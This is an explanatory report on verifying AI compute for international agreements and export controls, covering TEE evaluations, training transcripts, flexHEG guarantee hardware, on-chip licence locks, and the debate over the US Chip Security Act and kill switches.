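Google did not want to reveal all of its code for running Gemini, but AVERI needed to know that the hidden parts could not copy its prompts. The solution from PySyft's designers was to have a tool confirm that the hidden code calls only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out. The evaluator can then trust the code without reading it. This is feasible because even secret code consists mostly of calls to ordinary mathematical functions in public software libraries.

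But Gemini also used Google's own versions of some functions, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also could not reproduce the TEE's operating system, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. A rival government would probably not accept an arrangement in which Google developed the model, operated the cloud and helped check the evidence.

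A government would also need to know that the model tested in the TEE was the one customers use. A developer could submit a safer version for testing and offer customers another. The evaluators could record a hash of the tested weights, but somebody would then have to attest the machines that serve customers and compare the hashes.

Neither trial used more than one GPU, and Trask, Messing and colleagues say the next step is to use larger clusters. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes using purpose-built processors for the same kind of evaluation, in which each side keeps its secrets from the other.

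### Training transcripts

Testing a finished model reveals little about how much computing was used to train it, so a verifier needs evidence from the training itself. Shavit's 2023 paper proposed a way to collect that evidence, and the proposal has shaped most of the later work.

During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights in its memory. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware pauses at random moments, copies those weights to the owner's storage and keeps a hash of them. The developer cannot prepare a false set of weights because it does not know when the firmware will make the next copy.

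The developer also keeps a transcript of the run, which contains the settings, the random seed, the training data in order, and complete copies of the weights, called checkpoints, saved at regular intervals. An inspector who finds a snapshot on a chip asks for the transcript of the run that produced it. A snapshot can identify its run because its millions of numbers will almost never match another run's by chance.

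Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, trains from the first of each pair on the declared data and compares the result with the second. The two only have to match approximately, because tiny hardware variations make identical runs drift apart. Jia and colleagues suggested this method in 2021 to help people prove that they had trained a model they claimed to own.

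Inspectors need to examine only a sample of chips. If a fraction *q* of all chips took part in a forbidden run, and each chip takes *f* snapshots a day on average, the number of chips to inspect in a period of *T* days for a probability *p* of catching the run is

*s* ≥ log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*(1 − e<sup>−*fT*</sup>))

A training run of 1.27 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations completed in 30 days would occupy about 49,000 H100s, or 0.49 per cent of a world stock of ten million. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip in the run has a 95 per cent chance of holding at least one after 30 days. Inspectors would need to examine about 490 chips a month, or 6,000 a year, to have a 90 per cent chance of finding the run. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so six inspectors could do this work.

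This is encouraging, but it depends on favourable assumptions. If there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, an estimate Koopmanschap and Barten cite, the work would roughly double. Snapshots taken before a run passes the limit are not incriminating, so the calculation guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the limit. Like location checks, the inspections need a complete list of chips.

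Shavit left open the harder problem of telling a true transcript from a forged one. Other researchers had already fooled the 2021 method. For example, a developer might join the records of two different runs, so that every segment is genuine except the one where they meet. A verifier who re-ran ten segments out of a thousand would have a 1 per cent chance of picking the false segment.

Choi and colleagues proposed several defences later in 2023, which Baker and colleagues summarise. The starting weights and the order of the data should be verifiably random, which makes it much harder to design data that lead to a chosen result. Models also briefly memorise the data they were just trained on, so a verifier can test each checkpoint for signs of the data reportedly used just before it. This test takes little enough computation to run on every segment.

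Shavit also suggested that developers record a hash of their settings and data before training starts, when they can't yet know which weights a snapshot will capture. This works poorly for reinforcement learning, which developers now rely on heavily, because the model often generates its own data during training.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, reduced the need for large checkpoints. At every training step, their software records a short fingerprint of the weights, the data and the optimiser (the part of the program that decides how to adjust the weights). It signs each record and links it to the one before, then repeats randomly chosen steps to check them. If a developer joined two runs, the fingerprint at the end of one would not match the fingerprint at the start of the other.

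The software makes a fingerprint by projecting the weights onto a fixed set of directions. Liu and Sharma proved that changing only a few weights always changes the fingerprint. A cheat who wants to keep the fingerprint the same therefore has to alter many weights, which makes the repeated steps more likely to expose the change.

The method can also show whether a particular piece of text was in the training data, although it would not match a paraphrase. The overhead was modest. A run with a 2-billion-parameter model took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. That model is only a two-hundredth of the size of the one in the earlier example, so it is not yet known whether the overhead stays this low at the scale that governments care about.

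Checking what chips compute has become a common part of treaty proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, of which four include cryptographic proof of training and three include re-running declared work.

### What a TEE adds to a transcript

To keep the transcript secret without relying on a TEE, Shavit proposed that the developer and the verifier take it to a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. Building one that two rival states both accept would be slow and expensive. If the TEE is secure, the re-running can happen on the developer's own chips instead.

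| Step | Does a TEE help? |
|---|---|
| Keeping the transcript secret during the check | Yes, it can replace the trusted cluster |
| Proving which checking program ran | Yes, through attestation |
| Recording fingerprints during training | Yes, if the recording software runs inside it |
| Showing that a transcript made elsewhere is original | No |
| Deciding whether the code or data break a rule | No |
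| Finding chips that never report | No |
| Reducing the amount of work to repeat | No |

A TEE could also strengthen Liu and Sharma's method by using hardware to protect the software the method relies on. Their practical version assumes that the trainer cannot forge or alter deliberately obscured software running on the trainer's own machine. Obscuring the software may be enough to stop a researcher from cheating on a leaderboard, but that is a lot to assume about a state.

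Zero-knowledge proofs, which mathematically prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, would remove the need to trust the hardware. However, Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes up to a second to prove one training step for a model with 10 million parameters. The 400-billion-parameter model is 40,000 times larger.

Governments might also be able to check older GPUs that lack CC mode. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a TEE on the CPU holds the model's state and the checking software, while an ordinary GPU does the heavy arithmetic. The TEE recalculates a random sample of the GPU's work. The design is meant to prove that training protected individuals' privacy, but the same arrangement could suit government checks.

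Baker and colleagues describe a more ambitious system that would produce evidence while the chips work, using secure boot to keep the checking software in place. When loading a job, the developer would declare whether it is training or inference (running a finished model) and where in memory the weights and data will be. The software would check this declaration against what the chip is doing and sign a certificate, so there would be no need to trust records the developer assembles afterwards.

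A developer could still hide an incriminating certificate. To expose this, the chip could keep a count of the certificates it has issued, in storage the owner cannot change. Alternatively, each certificate could state how many chip-hours the job took, so a missing one would leave some chip-hours unaccounted for. The software would also have to check that every other chip in the cluster was following the same rules. Otherwise, a few uncontrolled chips could do part of the work undetected.

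### Can the program recognise a forbidden run?

All of this assumes that the agreed program can detect a violation from what it receives. What this requires depends on the claim being checked. The program can report a test score just by running the test, but to count operations it has to identify which work belongs to which model. Showing that nobody trained a model to design weapons requires the program to determine what the data mean.

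Even telling AI training apart from other work is uncertain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, using signs such as power use and network traffic. At that rate, a verifier sorting 10,000 jobs would get about 500 wrong. The jobs behind the 95 per cent figure also came from users who were not trying to deceive anyone. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a developer could disguise a training run by adding irrelevant calculations, or divide it among several data centres.

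Access to the code and data should make the task easier, but Baker and colleagues describe several ways to deceive a program that has both. A developer could hide finished weights in what looks like training data, then submit "training" code that copies them into place. It could disguise genetic sequences as something harmless. It could also declare a job full of pointless calculations, skip them, and use the time saved for a secret run on the same chips.

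The most concrete defence is to restrict how developers write their code. In ordinary training, each step adjusts the weights by a simple function of the gradients, which are numbers showing how a change in each weight would affect the model's errors:

*W*<sub>*i*+1</sub> = *W*<sub>*i*</sub> + *u*(*g*<sub>1</sub>, …, *g*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Here *W* is the weights, *g* the gradients and *u* the update rule. The checking program could run this loop itself and call the developer's code only for particular parts, each isolated from the rest. It could calculate the gradients a second way to check them, and limit *u* to, say, 10,000 characters, too few to hide a large model. A developer who wanted to cheat would then have to do so mainly through the code that runs the model and scores its errors, so the verifier could concentrate on that code.

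Data are harder to restrict. The program could compare word frequencies with those of normal text, trace samples back to public datasets, or use another AI model to check the samples. But legitimate data can look strange, especially when a developer is trying something new, and a determined cheat could plant coded messages in a public dataset years in advance. In a large cluster, only some GPUs handle the input data, so a program on one chip may have no access to the data it is supposed to check.

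The Gemini trial suggests how difficult this would be in practice. The evaluators could not inspect all of the code, even though Google was cooperating, the model fitted on one GPU, and they needed to know only that the code would not leak their prompts. A state that wanted to hide a forbidden run could claim, as Google did, that rewriting its code would take too much work, and a verifier would struggle to tell whether this was true.

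Baker and colleagues list detecting disguised code and data among the problems that still need research. They suggest that verifiers could securely store programs and examine them again when detection improves. This might deter a government that expects to remain in an agreement for decades, but it would be less useful against one that needs only a few months' lead, because the model would already exist by the time the verifier recognised the forbidden run.

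## The case for building new verification hardware

A government can rely on a checking program only if the owner of the chips can't tamper with the hardware it runs on. Supporters of purpose-built hardware doubt that a feature designed for cloud customers can stop a state from tampering with its own chips.

The most developed proposal is flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees). It would add a separate processor that checks an AI chip's work and a sealed enclosure that protects both from tampering. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned a three-part report from April 2025 that describes the design. The original idea came from David Dalrymple, who co-wrote the first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*.

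*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the report's third part, traces the weakness of commercial designs to how companies develop and sell chips. Chip makers rush to release products before their competitors, so they usually compromise on security testing, and buyers can't easily notice. A rival state would also worry about deliberate weaknesses. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle flaws in two American encryption standards.

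Even with better commercial security, the owner could still run a job outside the TEE. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out that TEE software can help verify how someone used a chip but can't prevent forbidden uses. They think it may still be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would find it hard to hide a major attack on its own chips. For verification between states, they would use it as a stopgap while better hardware is being developed.

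### A processor on the data path

In the full flexHEG design, all data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can read, encrypt or block them. A verifier would then not need to trust the chip maker's closed firmware as much.

The traffic between GPUs is important because a single chip's work reveals little about the whole job. Each GPU in a large training run appears to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication, and only the traffic shows that the GPUs are working on the same model.

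Petrie and Aarne explain how the processors could count the operations behind a model. Each processor keeps a log with a separate entry for every chip that has contributed to the data it holds. When a chip sends data, its processor attaches the log, and the receiving processor keeps the higher figure for each chip. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. A single running total would count A's 2,000 operations twice and give 5,000. With separate entries, A's processor keeps 2,000 for A and adds 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A log covering a million chips would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips normally exchange.

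This method depends on each processor having an accurate count of the operations its chip has performed. The processor could get the count from the chip's counters, instructions or power use, but an attacker might falsify any of these. It could also repeat a random sample of the chip's calculations and compare the results. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to have about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell GPU for this.

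The design would admit outside data only after an auditor had inspected it or a set delay had passed, to stop a developer from bringing in an earlier run's results disguised as training data. If the hardware stopped every run at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and delayed outside data by three months, a developer would need about two and a half years to reach 10<sup>27</sup> through repeated restarts. The delay would also inconvenience an honest developer whose new data had not been inspected.

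For a first version, Petrie and Aarne favour the network card that connects a server to the rest of the data centre, because companies other than the GPU maker can replace it. But this card handles only traffic on the wider network, not the data that GPUs in the same rack exchange over NVLink. To cover that data, the card would have to read the GPUs' memory, and a sophisticated attacker might be able to fake those readings. NVIDIA's confidential computing also currently blocks other companies' devices from reading GPU memory directly, so using the card with it would probably need NVIDIA's help.

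### A sealed enclosure and an open design

The enclosure would contain the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. One way to detect tampering is to embed a fine wire mesh in the walls and continuously measure its electrical properties. Drilling through the wall changes the readings, and the enclosure then erases the secret keys, so the chip can no longer sign valid reports. A battery keeps the sensors running if someone disconnects the power.

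The enclosure could also destroy the chip. Capacitors could send a damaging surge through it, or the chip could permanently alter thousands of tiny built-in connections that it needs to work. The capacitors would work with existing chips, but the connections would have to be designed into new ones.

Verification hardware needs to destroy itself when tampered with only if a state wants to guarantee what its chips will do in future. In that case, the hardware has to stop working before anyone can remove the controls. If the state just wants to prove what its chips have done, it is enough for tampering to leave marks that an inspector can find.

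Sealed modules for protecting cryptographic keys have existed for decades. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four products from IBM and Private Machines held the top rating under the American FIPS 140 standard, and nobody had publicly broken any of them. Petrie and Aarne still think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. AI chips also need cooling. A B200 can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape the enclosure without leaving an opening for an attacker's tools.

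Anyone could read the guarantee processor's design and firmware. Experts from rival states could compare the published design with detailed images of randomly chosen chips. If the states still didn't trust each other, each bloc could build its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different results.

Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one finished device in a thousand, partly by taking it apart. If a factory had secretly altered 1,000 devices, this testing would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one, but with 100 altered devices the chance falls to about 10 per cent. Sampling is therefore much better at enforcing limits on training than at protecting a model's weights, because a secret training run would need many altered devices, while one might be enough to steal the weights.

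The table compares the full flexHEG design with the protection on GPUs already on sale.

| | Shipped GPU TEE | flexHEG |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Hiding a customer's work from the operator | Proving facts about the work to outsiders |
| Where the security logic runs | The CPU's confidential virtual machine and engines inside the GPU | A separate processor between the AI chip and everything else |
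| Can the owner avoid it? | Yes, by turning CC mode off | Only by defeating the enclosure or the processor |
| Sophisticated physical attacks | Outside the threat model | The enclosure detects them and erases the keys |
| Firmware | Largely closed, with NVIDIA's signature | Open, with signatures from agreed parties |
| Rules on use | None | Optional |

### Thousands of small locks

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a design with no central processor. Thousands of small licence-checking blocks would be part of the AI chip itself, each controlling a simple but essential job, such as addition or routing data. A block would work as follows:

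1. When the chip starts, the block's usage allowance is zero, so its part of the chip does nothing.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, which the owner passes to the authority that issues licences.
3. The authority signs a licence for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and the block stops working again when it reaches zero.

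A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 per block. Ten thousand blocks would therefore need 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them, which could take thousands of precise edits per chip. The blocks store only the authority's public key, so an attacker has no secret to extract. Because the chip stops when its licence runs out, the method works even on a smuggled chip with no internet connection.

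The blocks can ration the chip's use, but they can't detect what it is computing. The authority would need another source of information to know whether the owner was training a model or forecasting the weather.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari of the University of Chester also thinks the size estimate of 40,000 transistors may be too low once designers add defences against attacks that read secrets from a chip's power use or disrupt its voltage to make it skip a check. Power readings should be a minor problem for Petrie's main design, which has no secret to reveal. Voltage attacks are more serious, although an attacker would have to make them work on thousands of separate blocks.

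The cheapest option needs no new silicon. It reuses the H100's performance counters and adds firmware that stops the chip when a counter reaches a licensed maximum. A hostile owner could tamper with the counters, so Ansari would use them for domestic rules with cooperative cloud companies and reserve enclosed guarantee processors for agreements between states.

### How close any of this is

Ansari's paper, published in April 2026, sorts 20 ways of governing AI hardware into categories by readiness. Some appear in more than one category because different versions are at different stages.

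| Rating | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Production systems or functional prototypes exist | Cloud billing records, physical inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Location checks based on delay, chip registries, attestation with commercial TEEs |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | Counting operations on the chip, checking workloads in TEEs, flexHEG, off-switches |
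| Speculative | No clear way to build it yet | Training runs that need several states' cryptographic approval |

The mechanisms a treaty would need most are mainly in the bottom two rows. Ansari based the ratings on published research, not tests, and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed.

Koopmanschap and Barten, writing in July, were more optimistic than Ansari about chips in monitored facilities, because inspectors who can't establish what the chips are doing can cut the power. On this view, better hardware is valuable mainly because it lets permitted work continue, which makes an agreement easier to accept. The two assessments can both be right, because Ansari graded individual technologies while Koopmanschap and Barten assumed that inspectors were already on site.

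Koopmanschap and Barten see finding hidden chips as the remaining weak point. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Guarantee processors that only produce reports wouldn't help with these smaller sites. Licence-checking blocks would help, because a hidden chip would eventually stop working, but the millions of chips already sold don't have them.

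### Years of development and little money

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the usual estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and 4 years to develop adequate hardware security. Ansari cites the same report for the estimate that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. On these estimates, if work began at the end of 2026, the chips would come into widespread use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

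Petrie and Aarne reach a similar range by a different method. They allow one to four years to change all the leading chip designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to become useless for frontier AI, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Adding flexHEG to existing machines could take only two to four years if it proved straightforward. They wanted flexHEG in data centres by 2027, in time for the largest wave of construction, but that now looks unachievable.

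The main response to the delay is to start with weaker protection. CNAS suggests starting with firmware-enforced licences on exported chips, then making tampering visible to inspectors, and only later trying to make the hardware tamper-proof. Petrie's earlier *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimated that existing chips could support firmware licences within about a year, and that the H100 appeared to have the needed security features. Firmware licences would be easier to defeat than 10,000 separate blocks, but attacking thousands of chips might still be expensive and unreliable.

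Funding is a more immediate problem. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecasting blog post from early 2026, reports that flexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024 and demonstrated an early prototype that month. The prototype measured power use, which is still far from checking all of a chip's traffic. No flexHEG projects were active by the time of the post. Petrie and Aarne's plan for a working system would cost between $10 million and $100 million.

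Some work on components continues. The blog post names two start-ups, Tamper Sec, which is developing physical protection for existing servers, and Earendil, which is working on hardware that destroys itself when tampered with. ARIA (2026), the agency that commissioned the flexHEG report, has also offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million under its Scaling Trust programme. The programme has nearly £50 million in total, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. ARIA confirmed that research on tamper-resistant hardware is eligible, but the programme aims to help AI agents deal with each other securely, so any benefit to treaty verification would be indirect.

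### Cost and single points of failure

As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne think data-centre owners would ordinarily tolerate an extra cost of 1 to 2 per cent, rising to 5 per cent to satisfy regulations and 20 per cent with strong support from top leadership. In an example from Aarne and Petrie, using separate security hardware from two rival blocs might raise the extra cost from 5 to 10 per cent. These figures are targets and illustrations, since nobody has built the full system.

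Repairs could be harder to accommodate. Meta's training run for Llama 3 used 16,000 H100s and was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Hardware faults caused more than three-quarters of the unexpected interruptions. Technicians can't easily replace a part inside an enclosure that is designed never to open. The enclosure could include spare chips, but the owner would have to pay for them.

Ansari's main technical criticism of flexHEG is that the guarantee processor is a single point of failure. It could also slow the chip down, because everything has to pass through it. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority result, so that one faulty or compromised processor couldn't determine the outcome. The two-bloc version lacks this protection, so either bloc could stop the other's chips by making its own processor return a different result.

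Licence-checking blocks have a similar weakness outside the chip, in the key that signs the licences. A thief who copied the key could unlock every chip that accepts it, and someone who destroyed all copies would shut those chips down permanently. Petrie proposes requiring several parties to sign together, using different keys for different batches of chips, and keeping backups in several countries.

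### Who could switch the chips off

Ansari considers remotely disabling chips technically plausible after more research but politically speculative. It would give the few states that control chip production, above all the United States, power over other countries' computing. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for AI treaties, has no power to shut down a member's reactors remotely. Even so, four of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include kill switches, and four include on-chip verification.

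Sharing control among several states would reduce the danger, but the effect depends on how many of them must approve a licence. The chips stop by default without one, so if any three of five states can issue a licence, it takes three refusals to switch the chips off. Requiring all five to sign would give each state a veto over everyone else's computing.

Petrie and Aarne also consider a guaranteed minimum speed at which a chip would keep running without a licence. The limit would restrict the chip's use very little if the minimum were too high, and the chip would be almost useless if it were too low. The authorities couldn't fix a security flaw in the guaranteed version without the owner's cooperation.

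Dalrymple originally envisioned flexHEG as a chip that would enforce internationally agreed rules automatically, without revealing to any authority where it was or what it was doing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concludes that compulsory enforcement of this kind is probably unworkable, at least at first, because a chip can't detect malicious intent, early devices would need physical inspections, and states might see binding rules as a violation of their sovereignty.

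The authors therefore also offer a version that only verifies. It gives nobody the power to switch off a chip, and it is easier to build because it only has to make tampering detectable. But a state that decided to leave the agreement could openly break the seals and keep using its chips.

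## The case against government requirements on chips

Chip makers, trade associations and some cybersecurity specialists oppose government requirements on chips, although they say they also want to stop smuggling. They argue that a compulsory mechanism gives attackers a new target, that untested rules burden companies that obey the law, and that foreign customers who suspect surveillance will buy elsewhere. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, might accept a location check from its supplier but object if the US government required it.

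John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, said in the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (3 March 2026) that the association could not support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He added that rushing to require unproven security features could damage global trust in American chips.

The industry's position in Congress has since weakened. In 2025 NVIDIA led a lobbying effort, with White House backing, to strip another export measure from the annual defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The House's final version of this year's bill contains three export measures, including the Chip Security Act. The newspaper attributes the change partly to lawmakers' anger at Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, but that anger doesn't affect whether the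 objections are right.

### A new target for attackers

A chip that reports its location has to exchange messages with a server outside the data centre. When the bill was new, Luke O'Grady of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American group, warned that attackers could exploit this mechanism to steal location data or disrupt the chips.

Stolen location data would be valuable because American government agencies, the armed forces and operators of critical infrastructure use the same chips as foreign customers. If manufacturers built the mechanism into every chip, an enemy could exploit a flaw to locate the most sensitive ones. Location software that ran only on exported machines would avoid this risk inside the United States, but not in allied countries.

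The original bill called for a study of ways to modify illegally acquired chips, and O'Grady thinks this could lead to a kill switch. An attacker who learned to trigger the switch could also shut down legally owned chips. If a hospital relied on those chips and had no backup, patients could be in danger. O'Grady adds that older chips might keep a flaw long after manufacturers had fixed it in newer ones.

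NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a company statement from August 2025, makes a similar argument and calls kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Engineers normally protect a system with several layers of security so that no single flaw can bring it down. A kill switch removes that protection, because anyone who steals its key or forges its command can stop every chip that accepts the command.

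The company points out that its GPUs are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. Many of these uses probably fall outside the Chip Security Act. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the draft bill excluded consumer hardware and edge devices (computers that process data where they collect it, such as those in cars).

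Both NVIDIA and O'Grady cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt phone calls and data. The government kept a way to recover each chip's key and listen in. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw in the part of the design that provided this access. Clipper ended up in only one commercial phone.

The flaw Blaze discovered in Clipper let users forge the data that the government needed to find their key, so they could keep the encryption and stop the government from decrypting their calls. It did not let strangers listen to calls, although O'Grady describes it as a flaw that allowed unauthorised access. Clipper is therefore good evidence that buyers avoid products with built-in government access and that users may find ways around it, but weaker evidence that hackers will break in through a location check, which also reveals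 much less than a phone call does.

### The H20 affair

The main evidence about foreign trust comes from China. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over alleged security risks in the H20, the GPU the company had adapted for Chinese buyers. The regulator told NVIDIA to explain the risks and submit supporting material, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

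In the English version of its statement in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator referred to serious security problems in NVIDIA's chips and to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It also claimed that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for tracking and "remote shutdown" was already mature. It did not identify a specific flaw in the H20 that outsiders could test.

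At that point the Chip Security Act had been before Congress for eleven weeks, and no committee had approved it. The proposal alone gave Beijing a reason, or at least a pretext, to question a chip that lacked the proposed mechanism. This supports the objectors' claim that talk of tracking can harm sales before any law takes effect.

NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors and published its statement against kill switches the following month. Outsiders could not confirm the denial because NVIDIA's firmware was largely closed.

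The US government had recently allowed NVIDIA and AMD to resume selling AI processors in China. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* reports that the two companies were received coolly there and had to reassure the authorities that their GPUs were not a security risk.

It is unclear how much of this came from fear of tracking. The same article says the Chinese government was wary of American control over its supply of high-end GPUs. It would have that worry even without tracking, because the US government can cut off the supply by refusing export licences. China also wants domestic companies such as Huawei to replace American suppliers, and a security scare about the H20 helps those companies.

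The affair didn't end Chinese demand for NVIDIA's chips either. Perlo (2026) reports in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* that in March the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China. If Chinese buyers are willing to go through smugglers, they probably want the computing power more than they fear a backdoor. The regulator may have different priorities, because it has to consider what would happen if many Chinese data centres depended on the same American chip.

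The objectors' wider forecast depends more on buyers in countries such as Malaysia, Brazil or the United Arab Emirates, because the United States wants to sell to them. China's reaction is a poor guide to theirs, because most of these countries have no domestic equivalent of Huawei to promote. However, Chinese suppliers could use the H20 affair in their sales pitches.

### Why an optional tool may not reassure a buyer

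NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional service. The company said that neither it nor any remote actor could disable one of its GPUs, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025). The service was due to start with Blackwell GPUs, which NVIDIA did not have permission to sell in China. Even so, the technology aroused suspicion in Beijing, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

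A foreign buyer could have good reasons to be suspicious of a tool like this, even if it is read-only and cannot be used to switch off GPUs. The tool sends information to an American company, and the US government might order the company to hand it over. A foreign ministry of defence may not want Washington to have an up-to-date list of its GPUs.

Reading the location tool's open source code would not rule out a hidden function in NVIDIA's closed firmware. NVIDIA could add such a function without the tool, but a law that requires tracking might make a buyer think the US government is more likely to ask for one.

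The tool also stopped being optional for some companies. By November 2026 NVIDIA was requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to join a monitoring programme if they wanted to be official partners, according to a report covered in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The requirement for neoclouds outside the United States followed at the end of the month. A customer who installed the tool voluntarily in the spring could therefore face a requirement by winter, without any new law.

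American lawmakers have given buyers another reason to worry about future requirements. In 2025 Representative Bill Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he later co-sponsored, required only tracking. But in November 2026 he said he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require companies to have a licence to operate advanced GPUs and prevent a chip from connecting until someone had verified the licence.

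DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify a chip's location. It objects to a government mandate because a mandate would give the impression that Washington is tightening its control over American AI technology. Better engineering would not fully answer this objection, since a foreign customer may trust the same software less when the US government requires it.

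### The burden on lawful sales

Some of the predicted drawbacks depend heavily on the mechanism. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy expects chips to need extra components, more power and more processing time, which could slow the development of leading AI models. New security hardware could have these effects, but a timed ping on existing chips is unlikely to. Even if a daily check occupied a GPU for one second, it would take up about 0.001 per cent of the chip's time.

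A more practical problem is that some operators keep their data centres off the internet for security reasons, so their chips cannot answer a distant server. Trade associations opposing the bill raised this, and asked for a technical review by NIST, the US standards agency, before Congress required anything. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that the bill does not mandate a particular technology and that operators of offline sites could use on-site audits.

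Audits and paperwork also take up some of honest sellers' time. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a regional hub in Malaysia. After the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, Rudometkin said that customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance, and he worried about "vilifying an entire region".

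His main complaint, though, was about the new licensing rules. He said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if a promise to use it helped customers get approval. He is only one seller, and he was discussing NVIDIA's tool on the day his supplier made it compulsory for some customers. Still, his answer suggests that a company struggling to get licences may see a location check as a way to sell more.

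Under a separate rule, NVIDIA requires its data-centre customers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China, and foreign companies can lose business by complying. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, quotes the reaction that the rule "will definitely hurt business". But those losses would come from turning away Chinese customers, so they are weak evidence of whether other buyers would reject chips that report their location.

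The burden is also harder to justify if tracking catches few smugglers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which might belong to a cloud run by Google or Microsoft, or to a Chinese shell company training a model. The chip's location would be the same in both cases, so investigators would need to know who controls the server to tell them apart.

NVIDIA has also argued that little smuggling takes place. When asked in October whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling, the company did not answer directly but said that governments and media had found only "insignificant diversion", which it called a drop in the bucket compared with the computing power China already has. Huang admitted to the Senate in December that smuggling continues, but he gave no total, so his statement does not contradict the company's claim. Known cases cannot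 show that the total is small, however, because they leave out smuggling that was never detected.

### What supporters reply

Foster disputes the claim that tracking may be infeasible. In an MIT Technology Review interview published on 12 November 2026, he said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could implement the bill's location requirements. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes him describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this".

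Foster co-sponsors the bill, so he has an interest in this account. He said NVIDIA never put anything in writing, and the company did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. He also did not ask NVIDIA why it was not tracking chips voluntarily if it could.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes NVIDIA as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop" and points to working prototypes on the H100. NVIDIA had also announced its own location tool about three months before Neuffer called the bill's mechanisms "potentially infeasible". His description might still apply to other companies' chips, or to a system that has to withstand determined cheating, but it doesn't fit basic location software for NVIDIA's recent GPUs.

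The advocacy group also accuses the trade associations of creating a Catch-22 by demanding proof that the technology works at global scale while opposing the deployment that would provide it. This is a fair criticism, but Congress could get evidence without a worldwide mandate. A trial with a few thousand chips in several countries could show how often compliant machines fail the check. NVIDIA's requirement for neoclouds could provide similar evidence if the company published the results.

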